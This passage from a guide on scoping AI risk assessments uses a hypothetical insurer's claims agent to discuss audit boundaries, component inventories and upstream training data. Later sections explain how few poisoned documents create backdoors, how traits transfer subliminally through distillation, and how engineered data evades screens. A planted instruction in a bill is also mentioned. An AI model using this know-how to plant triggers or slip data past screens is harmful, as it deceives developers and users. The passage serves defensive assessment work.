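Critics of this approach reply that most harms depend on context. An honest claimant and a fraudster might both ask a model for a letter describing a broken leg. The letters could be identical, and examining the model would not reveal whose leg was broken. Even dangerous abilities depend partly on what surrounds the model. Tools can add to them, and Brundage and colleagues observe that a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if strong controls are in place. To find out what a model could do in any setting, an assessor must test it with good tools and with its safeguards weakened or removed. Those results are valuable, but they don't show how any particular product behaves.

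For a particular product, the deployed system is usually a better unit because it is what customers encounter, and its owner can change it if the assessor finds a fault. Its main disadvantage is that it keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in instructions, filters, data sources or tool access that make earlier audit results out of date even though the model is unchanged. Suppose the invented insurer raises the limit on payments its agent can approve without a human check from €500 to €5,000. Every test of the model would give the same result as before, but the largest payment the agent could get wrong on its own would be ten times as big.

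Brundage and colleagues argue that assessments of companies developing the most capable models should cover the whole company. They worry that auditors will otherwise make abstraction errors about the company's overall risk. An auditor might approve a well-controlled public product and never see an internal version with wider permissions. A company might protect the interface that its customers use but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed.

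They want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters partly because a full account of how a company uses its computers can reveal a training run or an internal use that nobody mentioned. By examining governance, auditors can learn who wrote a document and what incentives the writers had, and so judge how far to trust it.

This argument is strongest for a developer with many models and secrets worth stealing, but part of it also applies to the invented insurer. The insurer might have a second agent, for lost luggage, that can open the same medical files with fewer restrictions. Someone assessing only the claims agent would have no reason to ask about it. A full company audit would be excessive for most insurers. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit may concentrate on one part if the auditors relate their conclusions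 to the whole.

Even a company-wide scope leaves out some harms. Brundage and colleagues limit their audits to harms that can be linked directly to a company's action or inaction. They exclude what they call structural risks, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI. As a check, they compared their four categories of risk with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The categories covered every case that involved a highly capable general-purpose system and did very significant harm. This offers some reassurance about sudden failures, but it is weak evidence about slow or widely spread harms because they rarely produce an incident that anyone could report.

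Some harms require a still wider unit of assessment because no single company causes them. Hospitals' agents might learn to write bills that insurers' agents accept, and insurers might respond by refusing more claims. Travellers would then suffer even though each company's system was doing what its owner wanted. A whole ecosystem is hard to assess because nobody runs it or has data on all of it. A regulator or trade association would be better placed to try than a single insurer.

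Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify the harm. Assessing the model makes sense when the harm is help with weapons, but when it is a wrong payment, the assessor needs to examine the deployed system and whatever feeds into it. The rest is mostly a dispute about scarce time and money, because experts who are testing a model cannot examine the products built on it at the same time.

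### What standards and laws require

Four prominent standards and legal texts differ in how much of an AI system's surroundings they bring into scope.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under its Map function, organisations establish the context of a system before they measure its risks. They document its purpose, where people will use it and its likely effects on individuals and society, and identify the risks of all its components, including third-party software and data. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how the intended and foreseeable uses of an AI system could affect individuals and societies. Both documents encourage organisations to think about outcomes but leave them considerable freedom to decide where the assessment stops.

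Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will bind providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop them or market them under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 9* web page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. They must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and any other risks revealed by data collected after launch.

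The article therefore starts from outcomes, although it doesn't cover every outcome a company might care about. Privacy is a fundamental right, so a leak of medical records would clearly count. An insurer's loss from overpaying a hospital probably would not count. A wrongly refused claim might count if it prevented a traveller from getting treatment.

Paragraph 3 then limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. A risk can meet this test even if its source is outside the provider's control, so excluding all such risks would repeat the Chesapeake officials' mistake of 1992. The hypothetical insurer cannot redesign a hospital's billing agent, but it can design its own agent to query unusual bills, so the risk from those bills would remain in scope.

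Other parts of the Act support this reading. The recital (explanatory passage) that accompanies Article 9, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes risks from the interaction between an AI system and its environment. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also covers interaction with other AI systems.

Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 9 because an amending law postponed the date. That law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026.

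The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Settling travel claims seems to fall outside these uses, so Article 9 might never bind the invented insurer, but the insurer could still use it as a guide.

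The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice accompanies them, and its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, is for developers of the most capable models. The chapter is about models, but developers who sign up to it agree to consider the systems and software into which others may foreseeably build them. According to the European Parliament, developers are legally presumed to comply with the rules only if they follow a harmonised standard, rather than the code. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standard for general-purpose models.

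### Two outcomes and two boundaries

The invented insurer wants to protect two outcomes, correct payment and the privacy of medical records. Correct payment must mean paying exactly what the policy owes on each claim. If the agent overpaid 200 claims by €150 each and underpaid another 200 by the same amount, the insurer's total spending would be correct, but 200 travellers would each still be owed €150.

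Suppose travellers and hospitals can dispute a payment for six months, and the insurer keeps medical records for seven years. The two boundaries might then look like this.

| | Correct payment | Private medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | A hospital writes the bill | The insurer or one of its suppliers receives a record |
| End of the period | The six months for disputes run out | The insurer and its suppliers have deleted every copy |
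| Examine in detail | Incoming bills, document reader, policy store, price-lookup server, the model's decisions, payment service | Email, document reader and its subcontractors, requests that the model's supplier stores, access by staff |
| Measure or assume at the edge | General level of hospital prices | Hospitals' own security before they send a bill |
| Leave out, with a reason | How long suppliers keep copies | Whether the listed prices are correct |

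The periods alone make a large difference. At 10,000 claims a month, about 60,000 payments are open to dispute at any time, and after seven years the insurer holds records from 840,000 claims. A misread bill usually affects one payment, but a stolen password might expose the whole archive. An assessor who studied one month of claims could learn a lot about payment errors but almost nothing about the security of the other 99% of the records.

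Some connections fall inside both boundaries, but the assessor needs to check different things for each outcome. With the document reader, the assessor checks whether it gets the figures right to protect payments, and how long its supplier keeps the scanned bills and who can open them to protect privacy. An incoming bill might contain an inflated charge, which threatens correct payment, or a hidden instruction telling the agent to email out another patient's file, which threatens privacy. The price-lookup server belongs in the privacy boundary only if the insurer sends it personal details along with the treatment code. The insurer can check this by inspecting a few requests.

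The same change can also move the boundaries at different times. If the insurer switches to another document reader in March, the old one stays inside the payment boundary until the last dispute over a bill it read has closed, and inside the privacy boundary until its supplier has deleted the insurer's files, which may be long after the contract ends. An assessor working from a list of current suppliers would remove it from both on the day of the switch.

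### Signs that the components came first

A reviewer can often tell from the finished document whether the assessors chose their components before their outcomes. The clearest sign is a boundary that exactly matches a list somebody already had, such as the insurer's six declared connections. It's also suspicious if every outcome has the same boundary and period, unless the assessors explain why.

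The wording of the outcomes can also suggest whether assessors began with the model. Those who did tend to describe a component, as in "The model is 98% accurate", and add a harm afterwards. An outcome such as "travellers receive what their policy owes" describes something that can go right or wrong for a person. Test scores are very legible, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors easily drift, often without meaning to, towards what is most legible and away from what is most relevant to risk.

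A reviewer can check whether the reasons given for exclusions show that the excluded parts have little effect on the outcome. "Outside our control" and "covered by the supplier" explain only why examining a part would be awkward. A better reason would be that the price-lookup server receives only treatment codes and so cannot leak a patient's name. If the document gives no reasons, the reviewer can ask for them, as Canada's agency now does.

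When these signs are ambiguous, the reviewer can work backwards from one bad result, such as the insurer refusing a traveller's valid claim, to everything that could have caused it. If the document omits the second or third plausible cause, even as an assumption, the assessors probably started from a list of components.

Starting from a component can be legitimate. The supplier of the insurer's commercial model cannot know what each customer needs to protect, so it may reasonably assess the model in isolation. Its report should then make claims only about the model.

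## Listing everything that crosses the boundary

The invented insurer's two boundaries still depend on what its staff happen to know about the system. To check them, an assessor needs a list of everything that crosses each boundary, in either direction. Building the list takes six steps:

1. List the declared connections, using contracts, invoices and the system's configuration.
2. List the observed connections, using logs from a set period.
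3. Compare the two lists and explain every difference.
4. Ask each supplier what its own service depends on.
5. List what the system can change elsewhere.
6. Mark each item as controlled, contracted or neither, and as a point or a diffuse source.

Audit researchers have tended to neglect this work. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) drew 43 requirements from 74 publications on whether AI systems keep working acceptably when conditions change. Comments in a follow-up survey of 128 practitioners led to only one more requirement, that auditors should identify external components, assess how a failure or change in them would affect the audit's conclusion, and state how limited access weakens that conclusion. Only two comments prompted this addition, and nobody has rated it since, so it is better evidence of a gap in the literature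 than of strong demand.

### What a bill of materials records

Bills of materials began as manufacturers' parts lists. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners updated their guidance on SBOMs in July 2026. The updated guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), calls for each component's name, version, producer and licence, a digital fingerprint of its file, and the other components it needs. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see whether it is affected.

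A company can rule itself out only if the list is complete. CISA therefore wants authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. CycloneDX, a widely used format for these lists, lets authors mark a list as complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness. Authors can also include the outside services that the software calls and describe the data those services receive.

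AI versions of the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, also cover models and datasets. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for them, including how developers trained each model and where each dataset came from. The guidance also calls for a description of the system's data flows, such as those involving outside services, links between agents and use of the web. The group considered adding a system's level of autonomy but decided not to make it a separate item. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a tool that creates a signed record during training, including details of the training environment.

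The lists that buyers can generate today are much less complete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an open-source generator on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The average list scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and only 39.35% named any dataset. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but just 211 of those descriptions contained anything meaningful. Several fields, including autonomy, were empty for every model, perhaps partly because the generator couldn't extract them. Developers may know far more than they publish, but buyers who rely on these lists won't have that information.

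### Comparing declared and observed connections

The declared list shows only what somebody meant to connect and remembered to write down. Research on agent skills suggests that such declarations can leave out a lot. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces and found evidence that half could run commands on the user's computer. Whoever writes a skill can list its tools at the top of its main file. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 (about 13%) declared anything, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do.

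The researchers had AI models read the files and infer each skill's abilities, so the 59% concerns what skills could do, which may be more than they did. The omissions are not necessarily dishonest, because the field exists to spare users from confirming each use of a tool. Its designers never required a full list of a skill's abilities, but a reader who treated it as one would still be misled.

The assessor builds the observed list from logs. For each call the agent makes and each message it receives, a useful log includes the time, the other party's address, the tool and its version, and the claim concerned. The assessor should also get the network log, because an agent's log contains only what its programmers chose to record.

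A short period can easily miss rare connections. If each claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a connection, the chance that the connection never appears in a month's 10,000 claims is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. If each claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance, that rises to about 37%. Real use is also not random, so a service that the agent needs only for skiing injuries could be missing from the whole of June. The insurer should therefore repeat the exercise in another season.

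Suppose that 30 days of logs show nine connections. All six declared ones appear, along with three that nobody had declared:

- The document reader's output names a translation service that handled foreign-language bills.
- The price-lookup server's replies include the addresses of web pages from which it took some prices.
- Hidden details in some emailed bills name the software that wrote them, which reveals hospitals' billing agents.

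The insurer's agent never contacts the translation service or the web pages itself, so a log of the addresses it calls would list neither. The assessor finds them by reading what the agent receives, which can carry traces of them. A supplier could remove these traces, and a hospital's agent could send a bill with no identifying mark, so the count of nine is a minimum.

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) similarly compares the components that AI-written software declares with those it loads while running. It uses the standard measures of precision (the share of declared items that are in use) and recall (the share of items in use that were declared). The insurer's list has a precision of 6/6, or 100%, so an auditor who checked the declared items one by one would find nothing wrong, but its recall is at most 6/9, or 67%.

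A declared connection that does not appear in the logs also needs an explanation. The agent may use it only rarely, in which case the assessor should test it deliberately. It may also be left over from an earlier version. If its access key still works, the insurer should cancel the key.

### Asking suppliers what they depend on

The assessor learned about the translation service only because the document reader happened to name it. Usually somebody has to ask about indirect dependencies like this one. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, traced the dependencies of 1.43 million public skills on other skills, software packages and services. In two large package registries, 72% and 73% of the packages came in through other skills and did not appear in the skill's own declarations. Among dependencies on potentially vulnerable tool services, 93% were indirect. Skill authors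 copy and combine one another's work freely, so these shares may not apply to commercial suppliers, but they show that a list of direct dependencies can miss most of what a system relies on.

The insurer could ask each supplier four things:

- Which other companies' models and services handle the insurer's data?
- What outside content does the service read?
- Which of these can change without notice?
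- What does the supplier not know, or refuse to disclose?

CISA usefully distinguishes unknown information from withheld information. A supplier that withholds a name might disclose it under a confidentiality agreement, whereas a supplier that doesn't know the name has no inventory of its own. CISA also warns that because cloud services change so often, a new list for every change could overwhelm both sides. A dated list every three months, with prompt notice of a new model or subcontractor, would be a reasonable compromise. A later section covers how many layers of suppliers to pursue, which depends on their effect on the outcome.

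### What the agent can change elsewhere

A list of ingredients does not show what an agent has permission to do. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, proposed a format for recording this in June 2026. It refers to existing bills of materials for software and models, and adds the agent's authority:

- the tools it can use and what each can change
- how far it can act alone, and which actions need human approval
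- what it remembers, and for how long
- how much its access keys open
- which other agents it trusts, delegates to or shares memory with
- which of its actions leave a log

For the invented insurer, an entry might state that the agent can pay up to €500 without approval and can email any address.

Dutta and Moharir tested AgentRiskBOM on 13 open-source agents, using their public documentation. It covered 14 of 16 features, while among older formats an ordinary SBOM covered 1 and two AI versions covered between 1.5 and 2. They then used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to check whether each format had the fields a reviewer would need to notice a risk. AgentRiskBOM had them for every category that applied, while the SBOM had them for 10.5% and an AI version for 20.9%. Dutta and Moharir chose the features and categories and also designed the format, so the high scores are mainly evidence that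 it matches their own checklist.

They also made 33 changes to the completed files, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software detected and correctly classified all 33. It only had to compare two versions of a structured file, so the result shows that the format makes recorded changes easy to spot. If an engineer gave the insurer's agent a new tool without updating the file, the software would report nothing. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

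Their risk scores are suitable for deciding which agents to review first, but not for certifying any of them. Two scoring methods ranked the agents fairly similarly (correlation 0.73) but gave the same risk label only 46% of the time. On a separate score for whether investigators could reconstruct an incident, coding agents did best, averaging 34.6 out of 100, and agents that retrieve documents did worst, averaging 21.0. Many agents apparently lack the logs an assessor would need to compile an observed list for the inventory.

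The claims agent's permissions do not show every downstream effect, such as how its refusals affect later hospital bills. The insurer's lost-luggage agent might also read notes that the claims agent left on a customer's file. The assessor should therefore list the people and systems that read the claims agent's output.

### Tools that an agent finds while running

Declared and observed lists both describe the past, so neither can include a tool that the agent finds later. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) distinguishes agents that follow a fixed workflow from those that explore services as they work and cannot be fully mapped in advance. The security organisation OWASP (2025) lists the poisoning of components that agents pick up while running among its ten main risks.

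Better inventory software solves only part of this problem. *AgentFlow* (2026) reports that existing tools mostly list models and packages and recover few of the links between an agent and the things it uses. Its own method finds many more by analysing the program's code, but *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* points out that such analysis misses components that load only under particular conditions. Listed tools can also change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends including tool servers in inventories because they can feed new instructions to an agent while it works. The inventory it proposes would also cover the agent's standing instructions and initial memory, but no working version exists yet.

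A record of each run would come closer to what the assessor needs. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes recording which skills were available in a run, which ones the agent selected and activated, and which it excluded, along with their versions. Investigators could then find out what the agent used on a disputed claim. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) makes a similar case for software, where an ordinary bill of materials cannot show which model and tools produced a change or whether a person reviewed it. The drawback is the extra work of linking records from several logs.

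The insurer could also take the simpler option of blocking every tool it hasn't approved. Claims work is repetitive enough that the agent would probably lose little of its value, whereas a research assistant might lose much of its value under the same rule. The block would apply only to the agent's own connections, so the document reader could still switch to a different translation service.

### Marking the insurer's nine connections

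The last step is to mark each item by the insurer's power over it and by how it enters the system. An item is controlled if the insurer can change it directly, and contracted if the insurer has an agreement with whoever runs it. Water managers classify pollution by how it enters. A sewage pipe is a point source because its pollution enters at one identifiable place, while fertiliser that washes off thousands of fields is a diffuse source because it enters in small amounts from many places.

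The invented insurer's list might look like this, assuming that another company runs the price-lookup server.

| Connection | Found in | Insurer's power | Type of source | What the agent can change through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | Both lists | Contracted | Point | Adds to any requests the supplier stores |
| Policy store | Both lists | Controlled | Point | Nothing, if access is read-only |
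| Document reader | Both lists | Contracted | Point | Adds medical records to the supplier's files |
| Price-lookup server | Both lists | Contracted | Point | Nothing |
| Payment service | Both lists | Contracted | Point | Moves money |
| Email | Both lists | Contracted | Point for the service, diffuse for incoming messages | Sends text and files to anyone |
| Translation service | Logs only | Neither | Point | Receives the text of bills, through the document reader |
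| Web pages | Logs only | Neither | Diffuse | Nothing |
| Hospitals' billing agents | Logs only | Neither | Diffuse | May influence later bills |

The insurer neither controls nor has a contract with any of the three undeclared connections, which is to be expected because the declared list came largely from contracts. It can still press the document reader's supplier to replace the translation service, but it has no similar way to influence a hospital's agent. As in the Chesapeake, these marks help to decide who can act, but they are not a reason to leave anything out of the count.

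How the assessor examines a source depends on its type. The assessor can learn a lot about the translation service from one set of test bills. Diffuse sources need sampling, because checking one web page reveals almost nothing about the others. A single line in the table can also cover sources that differ greatly. If one hospital chain sent a third of all the bills, its billing agent should have its own line as a point source.

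### Signs that the list is incomplete

One sign of an incomplete list is a bad outcome that no listed source explains. Suppose staff investigate 50 wrong payments and trace 38 to faults in listed connections. Some of the other 12 may be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Rerunning those claims several times with the same inputs would help show which ones. Any that are still unexplained suggest a missing source, much as the unbalanced nitrogen budget did at Hubbard Brook.

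Patterns among the unexplained cases can narrow the search for what is missing from the list. If most of these cases involved bills in Thai, the assessor would have reason to ask about translation even if it appeared in no log. The list might still be incomplete if staff explained all 50 payments, because they could have blamed the document reader for mistakes that the translation service made.

The other sign is a connection in the logs that has no owner. Nobody at the insurer knows who approved it, what it is for or who would be told if it changed. The cause may be harmless, such as a forgotten trial or a software update that added a feature. The insurer should either find an owner for it or block it in a test copy of the system to see what stops working. Until then, the insurer should list it as unknown.

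## Assessing upstream data and models

The invented insurer lists the commercial model as one of its nine connections, a point source under contract. But the model depends on a diffuse source, because developers train models on text from a vast number of people and websites, and increasingly on text that other models wrote. The insurer will never see most of this text. It can still learn a good deal about how data affect its claims agent if it knows how the data reach the agent.

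### Four routes into the system

Data reach a deployed system in four ways. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In fine-tuning, a developer or customer trains it further on a smaller dataset, for example to follow instructions or handle insurance claims. In retrieval, the system looks up a document during use and adds it to the model's input, as the claims agent does with a traveller's policy. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

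| Route | How long the data can have an effect | What the insurer can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Until the supplier replaces the model | The supplier's description of the data, and the model's behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Until somebody retrains or replaces the fine-tuned version | Every example, if the insurer supplied them, and versions trained with and without them |
| Retrieval | Until the document leaves the store | The documents, who can edit them, and which ones the agent used on each claim |
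| Distillation | As long as the student is in use, even if the teacher is gone | Which model wrote the data, and whether it is related to the student |

Retrieval is the easiest to assess because the insurer can correct a document and run the same claim again. If the policy store holds last year's version of a policy, the agent might pay a claim wrongly even without an attacker. Rerunning the claim once with the current version would expose the cause.

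Pre-training data is the hardest to assess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 4.8 model describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It adds that Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data. A buyer cannot tell from this description whether the model was trained on a particular website.

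Even the developer may be unable to trace a behaviour to a single document. The news article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reports that the company attributes some misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. Anthropic favoured training the model on additional stories in which an AI acts ethically. These stories seem meant to offset the influence of the earlier text, which comes from too many sources to remove one by one.

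The insurer therefore has to rely largely on testing the model's behaviour, and a supplier can weaken those tests without meaning to. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a safety test improved its results on that test but did not reduce misalignment on other measures that the researchers had held back. So the insurer should keep some of its test claims private.

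### How few poisoned documents are enough

Data poisoning means planting training examples to change a model's behaviour. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

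The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

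The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

An assessor who reads a random sample of the data would probably miss the poisoned documents. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, the largest dataset would contain roughly 155 million documents. A sample of 100,000 would have about a 15% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. Screening every document with software would be better. The acceptable level of suspicious material should be set as a number of documents rather than a percentage. Similarly, the Chesapeake limits apply to kilograms of nitrogen, since adding clean water would not reduce the load.

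Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and in fine-tuning with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. But gibberish is a fairly simple behaviour to plant, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The researchers also put the documents directly into the data, so the experiments do not show how many would survive a developer's filters.

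Tests of the finished model have a similar weakness, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. The insurer could run thousands of ordinary bills through its agent and see nothing wrong.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A dataset can also change a model without containing anything a reader would object to. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The instruction about cats is not in the student's training data, but the student may still become much more likely to name the cat as its favourite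 animal.

Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven further tasks. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the trait can also survive a faithful paraphrase of the data.

The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that it does not occur otherwise, while *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that transfer between different models was substantially weaker. An assessor can reasonably treat unrelated models as a lower risk, but the evidence of weaker transfer is a reason not to ignore them.

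Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the original weights. Transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one set of tests, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training. This fell to 19.9% with ChatGPT's instructions and 12.9% with none, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

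Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one of their experiments, a trait passed to the student with every size of add-on they tried. It also passed when they retrained all the weights, although in most of those runs it disappeared later in training. Transfer is evidently sensitive to the details of training, but LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

An assessor therefore needs to consider a dataset's origin as well as its content. Suppose the invented insurer fine-tunes its commercial model on 20,000 synthetic claim summaries. Even if staff read every summary and found no fault, they would still need to know which model wrote them, what instructions it had, and whether it shares a base with the model they are training. They should then test the fine-tuned model under the claims agent's real instructions, since a test under different instructions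 could miss the effect.

### Data that pass a screen

Developers screen training data with both software and human readers. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass a screen similar to Anthropic's own and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. Claude could test its data against the screen, which an outside attacker might not be able to do, so the experiment shows that the screen can fail but not how often it does. Passing a screen is weaker evidence that a dataset is safe if its author could keep revising and resubmitting it until it passed.

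Training data can cause harm even if nobody intends it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset looked ordinary, but Anthropic found after release that training on it had made the model more dishonest.

Researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, so Ye and colleagues built software to search for more. It kept datasets that produced an unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning, read like ordinary training data, and led AI judges to predict the wrong side effect. It found 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. The search used a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets also affected larger models and models from other developers.

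Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behaviour that each of 64 datasets would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing, and a leading AI model was right in 86%. These datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so people might do better on ordinary data. Still, an expert's opinion that a dataset looks fine is weak evidence, and an assessor should at least get a capable model's prediction too. Fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing what it does would give stronger evidence than either.

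### Clean data that strengthen the poison

Even that test can mislead if the assessor trains the copy on the suspect dataset alone. Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with no visible effect can create a backdoor once somebody adds clean data of the same kind.

In the main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. They then trained a new student on the same lists plus 100,000 that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. This student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

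The explanation they propose is that the poisoned lists leave two things mixed together. Every list combines the task (continuing numbers) with the trigger (the name Michael), so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where *L* is the share of the trait that the student shows when it encounters the trigger:

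*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value *q* runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data that match it exactly. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is about 3% for the 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. If the clean examples are unrelated, *L* stays at about 3%.

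A more worrying experiment used examples in which a model games the way its work is graded. A student model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the special instructions used in training, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the dataset and the rest was clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under ordinary instructions, the same model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, so a standard safety test would probably have found nothing. Replacing the clean answers with maths problems lowered the rate under the special instructions to 6.0%.

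Souly and colleagues, however, found that the amount of clean data made little difference. The results may be compatible, because all the models in the Souly study were trained on plenty of clean text alongside the poison, which always provided a contrast. Clarke and colleagues mostly used two small language models and data they had constructed. Nobody has yet shown the effect in the pre-training of a large commercial model.

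An isolation run changes one source, holds the others fixed and measures the effect on the outcome. Given this finding, the assessor should train on the full mixture, then remove one dataset at a time and compare the results. Training on one dataset alone would have made both the poisoned lists and the clean ones look safe. In the German experiment, removing either dataset from the mixture would have reduced the backdoor to zero.

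Suppose the hypothetical insurer combines 5,000 examples from an outside labelling firm with 50,000 of its own past claims, and every outside example carries the firm's standard heading. Because the heading appears in only one dataset, it could become a trigger. The insurer should test the fine-tuned model on the same claims with and without the heading. It could also remove the heading before training, which Clarke and colleagues suggest but have not tested.

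### How far back to look

Pollution may arrive long after its release. Some of the nitrogen in fertiliser and manure soaks into groundwater, which moves slowly through soil and rock before it reaches a stream. In the Chesapeake watershed, this can take months to decades. Water managers may therefore see little improvement for years after farmers change their methods, even if the new methods work.

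Suppose, for simplicity, that a tenth of the nitrogen stored under a farm drains into the stream each year and the farmer stops adding more. The stream would still receive 59% of its original load after five years and 35% after ten. An inspector who looked only at last year's fertiliser records would find nothing to explain the nitrogen in the water.

An AI assessor who examines only the past year's data can make the same mistake. Suppose somebody published a misleading web page about hospital charges in 2022, a developer collected it in 2024 and trained a model on it in 2025, and the insurer adopted the model in 2026. The page could affect a claim four years after publication, even if its owner had since deleted it.

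How far back the assessor should look depends on how the data reach the model. For retrieval, the assessor should go back to the oldest document still in the store, and for fine-tuning, to the oldest example used for the current version. If another model wrote some of those examples, its history matters too. A cut-off date would not be practical for pre-training data, because the insurer cannot inspect the data from any year. It can treat these data as a boundary condition by recording the model's version and the supplier's description and measuring how the model behaves.

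Training data continues to influence a finished model as long as the weights stay the same. Further training can reduce that influence. Souly and colleagues found that additional training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Replacing the model could remove the influence at once, unless the developer trained the new model on the old one's outputs or reused the same fine-tuning data.

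A backdoor causes a further delay because it has no effect until the trigger appears. If the trigger occurred by chance in one claim in 100,000, the insurer would wait ten months on average to see it once. A fraudster who knew the trigger could use it at any time. Six months without an incident would therefore be poor evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

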